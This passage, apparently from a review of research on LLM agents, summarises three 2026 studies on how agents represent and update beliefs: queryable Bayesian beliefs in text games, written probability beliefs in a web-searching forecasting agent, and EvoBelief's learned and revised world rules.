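The engine shows its posterior at every step, whereas Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*, let the model query a belief on demand, with questions such as "where is the egg?". They argue that most world models for language-model agents only simulate what an action would do, which is a poor way to find out what is currently uncertain. For example, if there is a 2% chance of a car in a driver's blind spot, ten simulated lane changes will all be safe about 82% of the time. Querying a belief would give the 2% directly, so the driver could check before changing lanes.

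The experiments covered three language models in three text-based environments, including the household tasks of ALFWorld. The program starts by giving each object an equal probability of being in any container where the game could have put it. If the agent looks in a container and doesn't find the object, the program sets that container's probability to zero and rescales the rest. This is an exact Bayesian update because the agent always sees what is in a container it searches. The full system, which also warned the model about invalid actions, improved performance in every case. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained little in two of the environments because it already solved most tasks there, but it gained substantially in BabyAI, a grid world where the agent sees only part of the map.

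To check whether the model simply benefited from better notes, Kumar and colleagues compared the belief with a memory of what the agent had already seen. The agent did better with the belief, but the belief also gave it more knowledge. The belief lists only the containers where the game could have put an object, while the memory shows only that the agent hasn't found it yet. In one task, an agent without the belief ran out of moves looking for an egg, partly because it searched places where the game never puts eggs. With the belief, it searched only possible places and found the egg in the garbage can.

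Another comparison tested how much the probabilities themselves help. The researchers made some containers much more likely than others to hold the object and gave the program the true distribution. One agent received the possible locations with their probabilities, and another received the same locations in random order without them. Both eventually solved about as many tasks, but the agent with probabilities solved them sooner. This is expected, because with ten possible containers under this distribution, searching from the most to the least likely would take 2.9 attempts on average, compared with 5.5 in random order.

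Kumar and colleagues wrote the prior and the update by hand from knowledge of each game. They acknowledge that their results show only that accurate beliefs help a model, not how an agent could learn such beliefs in a realistic environment.

### Beliefs in words

In forecasting, nobody can write down the likelihoods in advance. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, built an agent that searches the web for up to ten steps before predicting whether an event will happen. After each search, the model writes a new probability, a list of evidence for and against, and any open questions. Murphy calls this Bayesian in style only, because the model revises its belief without calculating a likelihood.

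He also tried an explicit version. He asked Gemini 3 Flash to rate from 0 to 10 how typical the search results would be if the event were going to happen, and asked separately for the same rating if it were not. If the ratings at step $t$ are $r_t(1)$ and $r_t(0)$, the log-odds of the event after $T$ steps are

$$\operatorname{logit} b_T = \operatorname{logit} b_0 + \alpha \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log\frac{r_t(1)+0.5}{r_t(0)+0.5},$$

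where $b_0$ is the prior and $\operatorname{logit} b$ stands for $\log\frac{b}{1-b}$. With $\alpha = 1$, this would be Bayes' rule if the ratings were proportional to the likelihoods. Setting $\alpha$ below 1 tempers the evidence to avoid counting it twice. Suppose five articles repeat one report that should double the odds. Treated as independent, they multiply the odds by 32, while $\alpha = 0.2$ brings this back to 2. But the same $\alpha$ applies to every question, so five independent reports would also only double the odds.

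Murphy applied both methods to the same search results for 80 questions. The Brier Index in the table is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so higher is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 50.

| Method | Best $\alpha$ | Brier Index | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model revises its written belief | none | 70.4 | 0.088 |
| Formula, using summaries of the results and earlier context | 0.35 | 65.7 | 0.117 |
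| Formula, using full results and no context | 0.05 | 63.1 | 0.136 |
| Formula, using full results and the full history | 0 | 63.1 | 0.136 |
| Prior alone (the market's forecast, or 50%) | none | 63.1 | 0.136 |

The written belief clearly did better, even though Murphy chose each $\alpha$ on the same 80 questions, which favors the formula. In the version with the full history, the best $\alpha$ gave the evidence no weight. Asking the model directly for a likelihood ratio worked worst, because its ratios were too large and often pointed the wrong way.

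The comparison is therefore evidence against these likelihoods rather than against Bayes' rule. How typical a page looks differs from how probable it is, because a page can look ordinary under both outcomes and still contain one decisive fact. Ratings of 8 and 5 give a likelihood ratio of 1.55, which tempering at 0.35 reduces to 1.16. Even ratings of 10 and 0 would move a belief only from 50% to 74%.

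The written belief can change far more in one step. In one example, the agent forecast whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" by July 2025. Its probability rose from 5% to 65%, multiplying the odds by about 35, after it read about the executive order and Google Maps' label change. The probability later fell to 28% without a new search result, when the model combined earlier signs that the site used static maps that someone would have to edit by hand. The site didn't change in time. The formula could not produce the drop to 28%, because it updates only when new results arrive. But a change without new evidence could just as well be the kind of drift that made other models' forecasts worse, and the average of five runs on this question was 57%.

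Writing down the belief didn't help every model. On 400 questions, it raised the Brier Index by 3.0 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.0 for Gemini 3 Flash, but GPT-5.4 scored 0.4 lower, which could be chance. The gains came mainly on questions where the agent's prompt included a prediction-market price. Murphy doesn't know why the models differ.

In a smaller test, he deleted the agent's history after every step and kept only its latest belief, action and result. The score rose by 2.4, with an interval from −0.2 to 4.4. The written belief may therefore preserve most of what the agent needs, although this test can't show that it is a sufficient summary, as a correct posterior would be.

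### Revising the rules of the world

The methods described so far update beliefs about one situation or one user. An agent can also be wrong about how its world works, and then even a correct belief about the present state can lead to bad actions. EvoBelief (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) keeps a list of rules of the form "if condition C holds and the agent does A, then Y happens". It proposes a rule when a prediction fails or when the agent needs to know something to decide what to do. It can also run experiments to test rules.

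A rule can influence the agent's actions only after it has succeeded in at least two episodes and with at least two different objects. At least one success must come from a decision that the rule didn't influence, and all measurements from one experiment count as a single test. These restrictions address the same problem as Murphy's tempering, but they identify which pieces of evidence are independent instead of discounting all evidence equally. If a rule fails, the program narrows it to the cases where it still works, suspends it, or discards it.

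Adding EvoBelief's learned rules to an agent with no memory of past events raised its success rate in ALFWorld from 43% to 66% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 45% to 76% with GPT-5.4. EvoBelief's advantage over WorldEvolver, another method that learns about the environment, was sometimes too small to distinguish from chance. In a simulated reactor laboratory where agents had to discover a formula from their own measurements, EvoBelief completed 10 of 12 easier versions of the task and 7 of 12 harder ones, while the other methods completed none.

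Another test changed the rules without warning. An agent had to find the key that opened a door, and the correct key was blue for the first 20 episodes and green for the next 20. EvoBelief succeeded in 63% of episodes before the change and 76% after it, compared with 2.5% and 0% for a baseline, the same agent without learned rules. The baseline did so badly because the researchers had included steps that a language model wouldn't expect. In a version without those steps, the baseline solved about half of the episodes and EvoBelief about 80%.

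In one run, the rule about the blue key failed in episodes 21 and 22, and the program then set aside the evidence from before the change. The agent began succeeding again in episode 24 and confirmed the new rule in episode 26. Averaging over all past episodes would have been much slower, because the 20 earlier successes would still outweigh the first few failures.

EvoBelief uses no likelihoods, but its thresholds suit some worlds better than others. Suppose the key has a 1% chance of changing each episode, and the right key fails by accident 1% of the time. A Bayes filter using these rates would put the probability that the key has changed at 50% after one failure and 99% after two, so abandoning the rule after two failures would make sense. If the right key failed by accident 20% of the time, two failures would raise the probability to only 23%.

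The environment with the keys is deterministic, so the researchers couldn't test this difference. When they let rules guide actions after a single success, the agent did almost as well, at 68% compared with 70%, which they report as a null result for requiring independent confirmation. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that environments with random effects would need statistical tests instead of fixed counts. Such tests would require assumptions about likelihoods, namely how often a true rule fails and how often a false one appears to work, which fixed counts did not.
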